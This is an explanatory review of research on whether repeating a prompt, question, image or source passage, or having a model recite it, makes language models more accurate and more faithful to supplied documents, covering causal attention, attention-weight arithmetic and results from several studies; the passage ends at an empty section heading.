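# Does repeating or re-presenting context make language models more faithful to their sources?

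## What it means to repeat context, and what counts as faithful

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answers questions using what it retained from training and what is in its context. The context is all the text the model receives before it answers, including instructions, documents and the question. Re-presentation means repeating material already in the context, moving it, or having the model quote it. This requires no retraining and no access to the model's internals. It might have two distinct effects, making answers correct more often and keeping them closer to the documents.

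Suppose the document is a notice from a small museum:

> The Harbour Museum opens at ten. It closes at five from October to March and at seven from April to September. Last entry is forty minutes before closing.

A visitor wants to know how late they can enter on a January afternoon. The answer is 4:20, but the notice doesn't state that time, so a model has to combine two sentences from the notice to work it out.

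### The forms of re-presentation

The notice and the question can reach a model in several arrangements.

| Form | What the model receives, in order |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | Notice, question |
| Prompt repetition | Notice, question, notice, question |
| Question repetition | Notice, question, question; or question, notice, question |
| Source again after the question | Notice, question, notice |
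| Key sentence moved to the end | Notice without the sentence on closing times, question, that sentence |
| Recitation | Notice, question; the model then copies out the sentences it needs and answers |
| Accidental duplicates | Notice, other documents, the same notice again, question |

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested prompt repetition by giving the whole query twice with nothing in between. They also tested a version with "Let me repeat that" between the copies, and one with three copies. Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, included the source passage once and gave the question one, three or five times. They also tried putting the question both before and after the passage. Leviathan and colleagues listed partial repetition, which repeats only selected words or passages, among their ideas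 for later work, especially for long prompts.

A full repeat changes several things at once. The source and the question each occur twice, and the second copy of the source follows a copy of the question. If answers improve, we cannot tell from the full repeat alone which change was responsible. *Replay Before You Reply* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested these changes separately in models that answer questions about pictures. It compared the ordinary order (image, then question) with a doubled image, a doubled question, an image placed again after the question, and a full repeat of both. Moving a sentence tests the effect of order alone, because the sentence still occurs only once and any change in the answer must come from its new position.

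In recitation, the model writes the second copy itself. Before answering 4:20, it writes out the sentence on winter closing and the sentence on last entry. It may miscopy these sentences or pick the wrong ones, which cannot happen when software pastes in the whole text.

Repetition can also be unintentional. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection for passages related to the question and adds them to the context for the model to answer from. A museum may publish the same notice on its website and in a leaflet, and the search may return both. *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (2026) traces near-identical passages to duplicate documents and to chunking, which cuts documents into short passages before they are indexed. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that RAG systems usually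 retrieve 10 to 50 passages per question, and that standard software for building these systems does not filter the passages before adding them to the prompt.

### How a model takes in its context

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes an internal representation of each token, using a mechanism called attention to draw on other tokens. Most chat models use causal attention, in which each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. In the ordinary prompt the museum notice comes first, so the model processes "closes at five" without access to the word "January" in the question. If the question comes first, the model processes it without access to the notice. Tokens in a second copy can draw on the entire first copy, which is the main theoretical reason to expect repetition to help.

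The model processes the entire input before it writes its first token, in a stage called prefill. It processes the input tokens in parallel, so a longer prompt need not add much waiting time, although a very long one can. It stores the results in the KV cache, named for the "keys" and "values" (the two sets of numbers that attention uses), and reads from this cache as it writes. New tokens can draw on everything in the cache, but they don't change what is already there. The model can therefore process the notice differently only if the notice appears again, either later in the input or in the model's own output.

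Many models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before the answer. Leviathan and colleagues observed that these steps often begin by restating parts of the request. The restatement is a kind of second copy, so an experiment on repetition has to keep the mode fixed, or the comparison group may be repeating the prompt too.

### What counts as faithful

Faithfulness is the degree to which the supplied source supports an answer, whether or not the source is true. Accuracy is the share of answers that match a reference answer, however the model arrived at them. An answer is true if it matches the facts at the museum. The three usually coincide, except in slightly awkward cases.

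If the museum does admit children free, the second half of the answer "Last entry is at 4:20, and children get in free" is true but still unfaithful, because the notice doesn't mention prices. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this strict standard. It splits an answer into separate claims, labels each one entailed, contradicted or baseless, and counts only entailed claims as faithful. In one example, a user asks about the rules for a free trial, and the answer adds priority email support, which no supplied sentence mentions. Such details differ between plans and change over time, so a company that treats its documents as the record has reason to reject the claim even when it is right.

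Now suppose the museum closes at four in winter, but nobody has updated the notice. "Last entry is at 4:20" is then faithful to the notice but false. It would still be marked accurate if the reference answer came from the notice rather than from the museum's actual hours. In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) create such cases by swapping names in real passages. In one, the Virgin Mary appears at Lourdes in 1858 to Kiyomori instead of Bernadette Soubirous, so the faithful answer is Kiyomori.

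In a third case, the context holds the old notice and a later email from the museum announcing that it will close at four from January. The notice fully supports "Last entry is at 4:20", but that answer leaves out the email, which makes the time 3:20. Here the email takes precedence because it is later, but often nothing shows which source is right. *aiXamine* (2025) describes the test set FaithEval as requiring a model to report such conflicts rather than pick a side arbitrarily. If faithfulness required only that some source support each claim, the 4:20 answer would count as faithful. The definition must also require an answer to take account of any disagreement between sources.

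Researchers distinguished faithfulness from truth before today's chatbots existed. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) examined machine-written summaries, including how much of their unsupported content was factual. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues wrote guidelines, called "Attributable to Identified Sources", for human judges to decide whether a source supports a statement.

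Researchers still disagree about whether omissions are unfaithful. *MAM-AI* (2026), on a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, counts neither omissions nor refusals as unfaithful, since neither invents anything. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, count a refusal as an error when the source contains enough to answer, and an answer as an error when it does not. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, objects that under the narrow reading a model could earn a near-perfect score with a single safe sentence. That is a good reason to measure completeness as well, but a weaker reason to fold it into faithfulness. Repetition might help a model find more of the relevant facts without changing its rate of unsupported claims, and a merged score would hide this.

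It can also be unclear whether a source supports an answer. The notice supports the answer 4:20 only if the reader knows that January falls between October and March. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) has a separate label for sentences that follow from the document only with outside knowledge. Its example is a summary that turns a document's mention of a golfer's green jackets into wins at the Masters Tournament. Nobody would object to the inference about January. But a golfer would think the document plainly implies the Masters wins, while someone else would think the summary invented them, so two careful judges can score the same answer differently.

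A correct citation does not show that the model used the cited document to produce its answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that names Berlin as Germany's capital and cites a document that supports this. The model could have produced "Berlin" from training and attached a matching document afterwards, which they call post-rationalization. They consider a citation faithful only if the cited document was among those the model retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. A reader who has the documents can check the first two conditions. Causal effect is harder to check because it requires altering the sources and seeing whether the answer or its citation changes, as Khan and Bhuyan (2026) did in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*.

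So "faithful" can refer to support, to use, or to whether a reasoning step reflects the model's actual internal process. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) distinguishes this last sense from support by the source, and a step can have either property without the other. Support is the relevant sense when the concern is whether an answer keeps to its documents.

### What an accuracy score can show about grounding

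Most experiments on repetition measured only accuracy, not faithfulness. Leviathan and colleagues compared outputs with reference answers on seven benchmarks. Shaier and colleagues marked an output as right if it contained a reference answer anywhere, so the museum answer with free entry for children would get full marks. *Orbit AI* (2026) points out that a response can contain the expected values and add unsupported claims, or stay within its evidence and still fail to give the expected answer.

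A higher score is stronger evidence of grounding, meaning reliance on the supplied source, when the answer is unlikely to have come from anywhere else. In a lookup task, the answer exists only in the prompt. For example, NameIndex, a test built by Leviathan and colleagues, lists fifty arbitrary names and asks for the twenty-fifth. A random pick from the list would be right about once in fifty tries, so if a second copy of the prompt raises the score, the model is getting more out of its context. Accuracy and faithfulness are nearly the same here, because any wrong name contradicts the list.

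Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) get much the same guarantee with ordinary prose in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*. Their passages describe fictional events, and the models could answer only 1 to 3 percent of the questions without the passages.

General-knowledge questions don't always come with a source. In one question from the tests by Leviathan and colleagues, a model must choose which of four combinations is a mixture rather than a compound. The correct answer is oxygen and nitrogen in air. The prompt contains the options but no document, so there is no source for the answer to be faithful to. Repeating the prompt may still be useful if it helps the model process the wording or compare the options.

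Reading-comprehension questions fall between the two, because the model receives a passage but often saw the same subject in training. Shaier and colleagues also asked their questions without any passage, and the five models still got between 31 and 55 percent right on SQuAD, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. A gain on such a test could therefore come from closer reading or better recall. Ju and colleagues argue that only a passage that contradicts the model's training can separate these, since otherwise the model may agree with the source by coincidence. Fictional facts avoid most of the problem because the model has nothing to recall.

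A perfect score on a lookup task like NameIndex doesn't show that a model is faithful in other tasks. Every NameIndex question has a single name as its answer, and the prompt contains no second list that contradicts it. A model therefore has little opportunity to add unsupported claims, and none to admit that the answer is missing. Testing whether repeating the prompt reduces unsupported claims in a page-long summary requires checking those claims, and the automatic tools for doing so make mistakes.

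Answering the question therefore takes several kinds of evidence. Theory about how models compute can explain why a second copy might matter, but not how large the effect is in practice. Controlled experiments that repeat or move text can show cause and effect, but they usually measure accuracy. Studies that check answers claim by claim measure faithfulness itself, but they bear on repetition only if the researchers also varied what the model received. Tests with distractors (text that does not help answer the question and may mislead), extra copies or contradictory sources can reveal harm, including repetition bias, a tendency to prefer a claim merely because it appears more often. Experiments on people who reread offer a comparison and perhaps some hypotheses, but people can look back at a page in ways that a model under causal attention cannot. Records of RAG systems and chatbots in use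 cover real documents and real questions, but many things change at once, so the effect of repetition is hard to isolate.

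## How a second copy changes what a model computes

To follow the effect of a second copy under causal attention token by token, suppose the source is "The fee is 40 euros. Members pay half." and the question is "What does a member pay?" To reach the right answer, 20 euros, a model must combine the price in the first sentence with the rule in the second.

### Which tokens can draw on which

If each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the source has ten tokens and the question has six. The answer position is the end of the input, where the model predicts the first token of its answer.

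| Token | What it can draw on in a single copy | What it can draw on in the second of two copies |
|---|---|---|
| "40" | "The fee is" | The whole first copy, then "The fee is" |
| "half" | "The fee is 40 euros. Members pay" | The whole first copy, then the same words again |
| "member" | The source, then "What does a" | The whole first copy, the source again, then "What does a" |
| Answer position | The source and the question | The source and the question, twice |

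In a single copy, the model encodes "40" without access to the rule about members. When it encodes "half", it has access to the price but not the question. In the second copy, the model can use all sixteen tokens of the first when it encodes "40", so it can encode it as a full price that doesn't apply to the person in the question.

*Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) works this out for any number of copies. In a grid with a row and a column for every token, a marked cell means that the row's token can draw on the column's. With k copies, the grid divides into k² blocks. Blocks that link a later copy to an earlier one are full, blocks within a copy are about half full, and the rest are empty. Full blocks make up (k − 1)/(k + 1) of the non-empty blocks, which is one third for two copies and two thirds for five.

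The answer position can draw on every word with or without a second copy, so the copy adds no new information. If the answer improves, it must be because the model has encoded the earlier tokens better, there are more of them, or they are in a more useful place. Better encoding could help because a model passes its tokens through a stack of layers, and at each layer the answer position draws on what the earlier tokens hold at that stage. If no earlier token has connected the price, the rule and the question, the answer position has to connect them in the layers that remain. The tokens in a second copy can make some of those connections in advance.

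### Evidence that the second copy holds more

The clearest evidence that models use this opportunity comes from work on embeddings, the lists of numbers that search software compares to judge whether two texts have similar meanings. In *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) gave a model each sentence twice and built an "echo embedding" from the second copy only. One of their examples compares "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" with "She loves summer for the warm evenings". In a single copy, the model represents "She loves summer" identically in both sentences because it has not yet processed the endings. Averaging over all the tokens therefore makes the sentences look too similar.

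To test whether a second copy fixes this, Springer and colleagues had GPT-4 write sets of three sentences with the same opening. The second sentence paraphrased the ending of the first, and the third ended with a different meaning. They compared the model's representations of only the opening words in each sentence's second copy. These were usually closer between the first and second sentences than between the first and third. Since the opening words were identical, the difference must have come from the endings.

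Echo embeddings also did better on a standard collection of embedding tests. Without further training, the average score for Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, rose from 45.88 to 55.07. After the researchers fine-tuned the model (trained it further) to produce embeddings, the gain was much smaller, from 63.98 to 64.68, so training can apparently make up for most of what a model misses when it reads a text only once.

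The final token of a single copy resembles the answer position, since it can draw on the whole sentence. But without further training, embeddings taken from that token alone had an average score of 32.52, well below embeddings averaged over all the tokens. Springer and colleagues suggest that the final token depends on information in earlier tokens, which had no access to the ending. This is the argument from the fee example, but they left it as a hypothesis, and one of their comparisons complicates it. When they instructed the model to summarize the sentence in one word and took the embedding from the final token, the average score was 54.96, nearly the same as with two copies. The right instruction can therefore get a model to gather the information from a single copy, although Springer and colleagues found this method more sensitive to the exact wording.

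In two studies, repeating the input worked better than removing causal attention, the seemingly more direct remedy. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned a model without causal attention, it scored 64.23, better than a single copy under causal attention but worse than two. Kukić and colleagues found the same ordering in sequence labeling, where a model labels each word, for instance as part of a person's name. They fine-tuned seven open models on four datasets, and repetition had the highest average for all seven, ahead of removing causal attention from every layer or only from the middle ones. Its lead over the better alternative ranged from 0.1 to 3.1 points on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed and false labels. They reported whichever number of copies scored best for each model, which somewhat inflates repetition's lead.

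Kukić and colleagues also found that more than two copies often helped, whereas earlier work on whole-sentence embeddings had found no gain beyond two. They suggest that each extra copy lets the model do more processing for every token. If so, repetition provides extra computation as well as better access to the context.

### Models with limited memory

Recurrent models have another reason to benefit from a second copy. A recurrent model compresses everything it has processed into a fixed-size memory instead of keeping a KV cache that grows with the input. This reduces the memory and compute needed for long inputs, but forces the model to discard information. If the question comes first, the model can keep only what is relevant to it, but if the document comes first, the model has to choose what to keep before it sees the question.

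Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024), in *Just read twice*, related this to the old problem in theoretical computer science of deciding whether two lists have an element in common. A program that reads the lists once, in order, must store the first list to check the second against it, even if the first is much longer. If the program reads both lists twice, it can store the shorter one on the first pass and check the longer one against it on the second. Arora and colleagues proved that repetition lowers the memory requirement in this way for one recurrent design, but that it does not for another family of designs.

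In their experiments, giving the document and question twice raised accuracy by an average of 11.0 points across 16 models and six tasks. Two of the models were Transformers, the attention-based design behind most chatbots, which has no fixed memory limit. They still gained 8.6 and 10.0 points, so limited memory cannot be the main reason that repetition helped. All the models were small by current standards, with at most 2.8 billion parameters.

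The gains also varied by task. The largest version of Mamba, a recurrent model, rose from 43.9 to 59.4 percent on SQuAD but fell from 66.2 to 63.9 percent on TriviaQA, which supplies a document with each general-knowledge question. Models can answer many trivia questions from what they learned in training, so the contrast would make sense if a second copy mainly improves use of the supplied text. Arora and colleagues did not test that explanation.

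More recent work suggests that recurrent models have more memory than they use. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) trained a single recurrent layer of the size used in their language models to store pairs of tokens and return the second when given the first. It retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs from a 16,000-token input. Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce this ability, perhaps because it seldom rewards recall. When they repeated sentences in the training text and gave more weight to predictions that benefit from a long context, recall improved with no increase in memory. So a second copy may help a recurrent model because the model made poor use of the first, even when its memory could have held it.

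They also ran a test that comes close to measuring faithfulness. They replaced the answer in a document with a different one and counted how often a model gave the replacement. A small attention-based model did so 16.4 percent of the time when given the original question, and 73.8 percent of the time when the prompt instead ended with the four words that come just before the answer in the document. The strongest recurrent model went from 14.4 to 60.3 percent. Repeating a few words gave the models a place from which to continue copying. Most users couldn't apply this method, since it requires knowing where the answer is. But it suggests that recitation might work in a similar way, because a model that has started to write out the right sentence has given itself the same kind of cue.

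### Repeating an image with its question

Vision-language models usually receive the image before the question, so under causal attention they encode the image without access to the question. In *Replay Before You Reply*, Zhang and colleagues use the name Second-Look Prompting for repeating both the image and the question. The model can then use the first copy of the question when it encodes the second copy of the image, and it can use that new encoding when it processes the second copy of the question.

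They tested twelve models on twelve benchmarks covering material such as diagrams, visual puzzles and printed text. Nine models were open and three were commercial: GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Every model's average score rose, by 0.1 to 1.7 points, and for nine models the 95 percent confidence interval for the gain excluded zero. The largest gain they highlight on a single benchmark was 5.6 points, for Gemini 3 Flash on mathematics problems with pictures. In a separate test on five harder benchmarks, the newer Qwen3.8-27B gained 2.2 to 2.9 points, depending on how much reasoning it did.

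Repeating only the image or only the question helped less than repeating both. On average across three families of open models, the full repeat added 0.8 points, while a second image added 0.4 before the question and 0.5 after it, and a second question added 0.3. In three pictures that the researchers examined closely, the question shifted attention within the second image. When the question was about the color of a soccer player's bib, attention moved from the kicker and the ball toward that player.

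Zhang and colleagues then tested what information the second image holds. They gave a model the image and question, followed by an added block and the word "Answer:", and had it choose an option letter. When it chose, they let it draw only on the block and the word "Answer:", so any information from the original image or question had to pass through the block. They called this the scratchpad probe and ran it on 640 multiple-choice questions per model. The table shows the gain in percentage points over a baseline with no block to draw on.

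| Added block | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the image | +38.1 | +34.5 | +34.8 |
| White image | −0.9 | +35.8 | +34.8 |
| Image of random noise | +21.1 | +23.9 | +33.2 |
| Blank spaces | +40.9 | +0.2 | +29.2 |
| No added block, normal access | +44.4 | +39.4 | +33.8 |

The six models in the probe recovered 81 to 103 percent of the gain they had with normal access when the block was a copy of the image. For some of them, a white image worked as well. A white image contains nothing about the question, so these models must have stored information from the real image and question in the white image's tokens during prefill. Cutting the block off from the earlier input removed nearly all the gain.

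Qwen2.5-VL could use noise but not a plain white image. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because the model's image encoder turns every patch of a uniform picture into the same vector, whereas the other models add position information that keeps the patches distinct. They did not test this explanation directly.

A white image could also help in ordinary use. Placed between two copies of the question, it raised scores on the seven reasoning benchmarks by 1.6 points for MiniCPM-o 4.5 and 0.9 for Gemma-3-12B, compared with repeating the question alone. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B the difference was 0.1. MiniCPM-o 4.5 scored 1.1 points higher with the white image than with a real second copy of the image.

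### Where the question stands

*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) reports that placing the question before the image hurt performance in four of the five open models tested. This was unexpected, because the image tokens can then draw on the question. On NaturalBench, which gives credit only when a model gets a group of four linked items right, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.1 percent with the question last and 27.0 percent with it first.

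The early question did change how the model encoded the image, and in a direction related to the question. The problem was that the answer position gave little attention to a question hundreds of tokens back. The researchers tested this by blocking the answer position from drawing directly on the question. Accuracy on 250 yes-or-no items fell by 5.6 points when the question came last, but blocking made almost no difference when the question came first, so the model had hardly been drawing on it directly in that case.

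This qualifies the conclusion from the fee example. The answer position can use everything before it, but in practice it may give distant text too little weight. A second copy can therefore help just by putting the question closer to the answer, even if the model encodes none of the text better.

Placing the question before and after the image brought Qwen3-VL-8B's score back to 35.0 percent, and repeating both the image and the question raised it to 37.4 percent. Repeating only the question was less reliable in other models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B recovered only about half its loss this way. When Zhang and colleagues tried the same arrangement on three models, all three scored lower than with the ordinary prompt, and Gemma-3-12B dropped by almost four points.

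Abhinandan and colleagues also tested whether the order of the second copy matters. On NaturalBench, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 37.4 percent when the second copy of the image had its patches in the normal order, 37.4 percent when they were reversed, and 38.0 percent when they were shuffled. This fits the causal-attention account, in which every patch of the second copy can draw on the whole first copy. But each shuffled patch kept its label for its place in the picture, so the model still received a coherent image. The experiment also didn't test text, where shuffling the words of the second copy would destroy much of its meaning.

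Gemma-3's image tokens can attend to one another in both directions, so it should gain less from a second image if the main benefit is access to the whole picture. On NaturalBench it did, scoring only 0.2 points higher with a second image than with the question on both sides of one image. But on Winoground, which tests matching captions to similar pictures, Gemma-3-27B gained 6.5 points from the second image, while Qwen3-VL-8B gained 2.8. Access to the whole picture cannot explain Gemma-3's larger gain, so something else about the second image must have helped.

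### A second reading or extra computation

One possible explanation is extra computation, since every added token gives the model another place to combine and store information before it answers. The white image shows that this can raise scores even without repeating the source.

But extra tokens alone are not enough. Abhinandan and colleagues added up to 120 padding tokens to question-first prompts and found no gain, and extra copies of the image helped only slightly. Leviathan and colleagues likewise found that padding a text prompt with periods did not help. These results conflict less with the white-image result than they seem to, because Zhang and colleagues also found that blank spaces did little in ordinary use. This was true even for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, where the probe had shown that spaces could hold the needed information. Whether added tokens help seems to depend on the model and the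 kind of token.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to separating the two explanations by comparing two prompts of the same length. One put both images before both questions, so the model could not use a question when processing the second image. The other alternated images and questions. With both images first, MiniCPM-o 4.5 kept about two thirds of the gain that the second image gave over repeating the question alone. Gemma-3-12B kept about half, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B kept none. The gains were at most one point on a six-benchmark average, so the exact shares are uncertain, but they suggest that a second image helps different models for different reasons.

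In another test, on 447 logic questions, the researchers blocked the second image from attending to anything before it. Accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-32B fell from 59.3 to 55.9 percent, slightly below the 56.8 percent it reached without a second image. For this model, at least, the second image helps only if it can attend to the earlier material. However, the model was not trained with attention blocked in this way, which may explain part of the drop.

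Familiarity with the format also matters. One model trained only on single images initially scored lower with Second-Look Prompting (47.7) than without it (48.5). After 5,000 steps of training on repeated prompts, it scored 49.7, while an identical model trained on ordinary prompts scored 49.0.

For faithfulness, it matters whether a second copy helps a model read the source better or just gives it more computation. Extra computation might help a model work out that half of 40 is 20 without making it any less likely to add an unsupported claim that students get in free. Better encoding of the source could plausibly help with both, but none of these experiments checked answers for unsupported claims. In the closest test, models had to draw a box around an object described in words. Five of the six models that could do the task did worse when the image appeared twice, and scores fell by 1.1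 points on average. A second copy can evidently improve answers about a source while making a model slightly worse at locating things in it.

### How copies add weight

Repetition also changes how much attention a passage receives. At each layer, the model scores every available token for its relevance to the current position. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results, which gives weights that add up to one. The current position then receives an average of the tokens' contents, weighted accordingly.

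Suppose "half" has a score of s in each of n copies, and m other tokens each have a score of t. The copies together receive this share of the attention:

n·e^s / (n·e^s + m·e^t)

The ratio of the copies' share to the competitors' is n·e^(s − t)/m, so doubling the number of copies doubles the ratio. In the formula, n copies have the same effect as one copy whose score is higher by the natural logarithm of n, which is 0.69 for two copies and 1.61 for five.

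A copy that scores two points above each of 20 competing tokens gets e², or about 7.39, times the weight of each. One copy therefore receives 7.39/(7.39 + 20), or 27 percent, of the attention. The same calculation gives the other figures.

| Copies | Same score as the competitors | Score two points higher | Score five points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.8% | 27.0% | 88.1% |
| Two | 9.1% | 42.5% | 93.7% |
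| Five | 20.0% | 64.9% | 97.4% |

Extra copies of a passage make the most difference when other text would otherwise receive much of the model's attention. If the passage already receives 88 percent of the attention, more copies can add very little.

The formula also distinguishes repeating the whole prompt from repeating part of it. If the whole prompt appears twice, the competing tokens double along with "half", so every share stays the same. The model encodes the text again without favoring any part, although the prompt as a whole gains weight against anything that appears only once, such as a system's standing instructions. If only one passage is repeated, the model encodes that passage again and also gives it more weight.

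That extra weight helps if the passage is the right one, but a false or outdated passage gains it too. Five copies of the old museum notice contain no more evidence than one, yet with equal scores they would together receive five times the attention of a single correction. This is one way repetition bias could arise without any judgment that the repeated claim is more reliable.

Real models depart from the formula for several reasons. The two copies rarely have equal scores, because their representations differ and scores can depend on distance. Each layer also contains many separate attention calculations, called heads, and some may score the first or the most recent copy higher. Attention also doesn't translate directly into influence. In the experiment by Abhinandan and colleagues, an early question still received some attention from the answer position, yet blocking that attention barely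 changed accuracy.

Recurrent models store context in a fixed-size memory, and Lindqvist and Orvieto describe two rules for updating it. Under the simpler rule, the model adds each new item to the memory, so an item stored five times counts five times. Under the delta rule, the model retrieves what its memory currently returns for the item and corrects only the difference between that and the new value. If the memory already returns the right value, storing the item again changes nothing. A repeated claim would therefore gain weight under the first rule but not the second, at least when the copies have identical representations.

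Keeping only the second copy in the KV cache should make it possible to test re-encoding separately from added weight. Leviathan and colleagues proposed this to avoid extra work while the model writes its answer. The model would answer from tokens it had encoded with the full prompt available, and each would count only once. If answers improved as much as with both copies in the cache, better encoding would be the more likely cause.

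## Experiments that repeat the prompt or the question

In February and March 2025, Leviathan and colleagues tested prompt repetition on seven models: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and DeepSeek-V3. They asked the models to answer without reasoning first. Two of the seven benchmarks contain math problems, from grade school (GSM8K) and competitions (MATH), and three contain multiple-choice questions on science and other subjects (ARC, OpenBookQA and MMLU-Pro). The team built the other two, NameIndex and MiddleMatch, to show what repetition can do on lookup tasks.

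They ran each multiple-choice benchmark in two formats, one with the question first and one with the answer options first. This gave ten tests per model, or 70 in all. In each, they used McNemar's test to compare the ordinary and repeated prompts on the same questions, ignoring those that both prompts got right or both got wrong. If 100 questions remain and the repeated prompt is right on 60 of them, the difference passes their threshold of p < 0.1 and counts as a win.

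Repetition won 47 of the 70 tests and lost none, which chance can't explain. The threshold is lenient, but if repetition made no difference, only about seven tests would pass it, with about as many losses as wins.

### Where the gains were largest

The largest gain was on NameIndex, the test with a list of 50 names, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave the right name 21.33 percent of the time with one copy of the prompt and 97.33 percent with two. In MiddleMatch, the model sees a list of 40 names or numbers, drawn from only ten so that most appear several times, and must say which one stands directly between two others. All seven models improved strongly on both tasks. Three copies often did much better than two on these tasks, but about as well on most other benchmarks.

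Causal attention is a plausible explanation, because the model can't use the question when encoding each name until the second copy. Leviathan and colleagues didn't examine the models' internals, so their results can't confirm this, but their test with added periods rules out length alone as the cause.

On the multiple-choice benchmarks, repetition helped more when the options came before the question than when they came after it. When the options come first, the model encodes them before it has the question, and a second copy makes up for this. Putting the question first would avoid the problem without lengthening the prompt.

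Repetition has the most room to help in the options-first tests and the two lookup tasks, which make up 35 of the 70 tests. Even if it won all 35, at least 12 of its 47 wins must have come from the other tests, where it also had no losses. So repetition also helped with ordinary math problems or question-first multiple choice, though less reliably.

The lookup results matter more for faithfulness than the general-knowledge results, because the lookup answers exist only in the prompt. However, people rarely ask for an item by its position, such as the 25th name in a list, and a model that improves at counting through names won't necessarily improve at finding an exception in a contract.

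### Repeating only the question

Shaier and colleagues tested repeating only the question. They took 500 questions from each of three reading-comprehension datasets (SQuAD, HotPotQA and Natural Questions) and gave them to GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and three smaller open models. Each prompt contained the passage, followed by one, three or five copies of the question. Averaged over the models and datasets, accuracy was 73.7 percent with one copy, 73.8 percent with three and 73.5 percent with five.

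Individual scores rose or fell by a few points. With five copies of the question, Llama-3.1 rose from 67 to 70 percent on Natural Questions, while Mistral 7B fell from 51 to 48 percent on HotPotQA. None of the differences was statistically significant. The largest gain in the study was Llama-3.1's rise from 24 to 30 percent on HotPotQA with five copies. The model had no passage in that test, so closer reading of the source can't explain the gain.

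Placing the question on both sides of the passage averaged 73.1 percent, slightly worse than asking once at the end. Adding each model's own paraphrases of the question to the prompt didn't help either, and DeepSeek-V3 fell from 73 to 69 percent on Natural Questions at the highest level of repetition.

Both studies tested GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, so the choice of models can't fully explain why one found large gains and the other found none. A more likely reason is that the studies repeated different things. When the question follows the passage, the model can already use the whole passage as it processes the first copy of the question. Repeating only the question doesn't change how the model encoded the passage, while repeating the full prompt makes the model encode the passage again with the question available. But this can't be the whole explanation, because putting the question before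 the passage also makes it available during encoding, and that didn't help.

The tasks also left different amounts of room for improvement. Three of the five models already scored 98 or 99 percent on SQuAD when the question was asked once, whereas Flash-Lite started at 21 percent on NameIndex. On Natural Questions, models of very different sizes all scored around 70 percent, which suggests a ceiling in the dataset or the scoring. With 500 questions, a score near 70 percent has a standard error of about two points, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of one point.

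Neither group ran the obvious experiment of giving large models both the passage and the question twice on these datasets. Arora and colleagues did this with small models on similar tasks and found large gains, but their models started from much lower scores.

### An earlier result with older models

An older study, *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2023), found that repeating the question does help. Xu and colleagues gave a model the question, then the words "Read the question again:", then the question once more. The apparent conflict with Shaier and colleagues arises because the two studies use "question" to mean different things. Most of Xu and colleagues' tasks were word problems or puzzles with no separate passage, so the question contained all the facts and repeating it was nearly the same as repeating the whole prompt.

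The researchers ran 112 experiments on 14 datasets. When answering directly, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gained an average of 3.8 points in arithmetic, 2.5 on common-sense questions and 1.9 on symbolic tasks such as tracking whether a coin is still heads up. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, improved in 71 percent of its tests but fell from 63.8 to 59.4 percent on one set of algebra problems. The researchers later added GPT-4o mini. Its score rose from 66.4 to 75.1 percent on a test of date calculations and changed by less than two points on every other dataset.

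One of their examples shows how a second copy might bring an answer closer to the text. In the problem, a woman feeds each of her 20 chickens three cups of feed a day, spread over three meals. The flock gets 15 cups in the morning and 25 in the afternoon, and the task is to find how many cups remain for the last meal. With one copy of the problem, ChatGPT did not use the 15 and the 25, calculated 60 cups for each of those meals, and answered 60. With two copies, it used the stated amounts and correctly answered 20.

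The first solution contradicted the text, so the correction made the answer more faithful as well as more accurate. Xu and colleagues picked this case to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often such corrections happen. They also found that ChatGPT's explanations reused more of the question's wording after a second reading. This is consistent with closer reading, although a model can reuse a problem's wording and still misread it.

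Most of ChatGPT's small gain on GSM8K seems to have depended on the instruction between the copies. It scored 77.8 percent with one copy, 78.1 with two copies and no instruction, and 79.5 with "Read the question again:" between them. Leviathan and colleagues found that a phrase between the copies made little difference on most of their tasks, so newer models may depend less on such an instruction.

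Xu and colleagues also found that accuracy on GSM8K peaked at two or three readings and then declined. When they added more copies of the question to Llama 2's prompt, the probability of the model outputting the question itself rose, while the probability of the correct answer generally fell. They suggest that a long run of copies sets a pattern, which the model continues by repeating the question instead of answering it. This may explain why extra copies helped on NameIndex but not on math problems, since a lookup task requires the model to copy something from the prompt.

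### Repeating only the most surprising words

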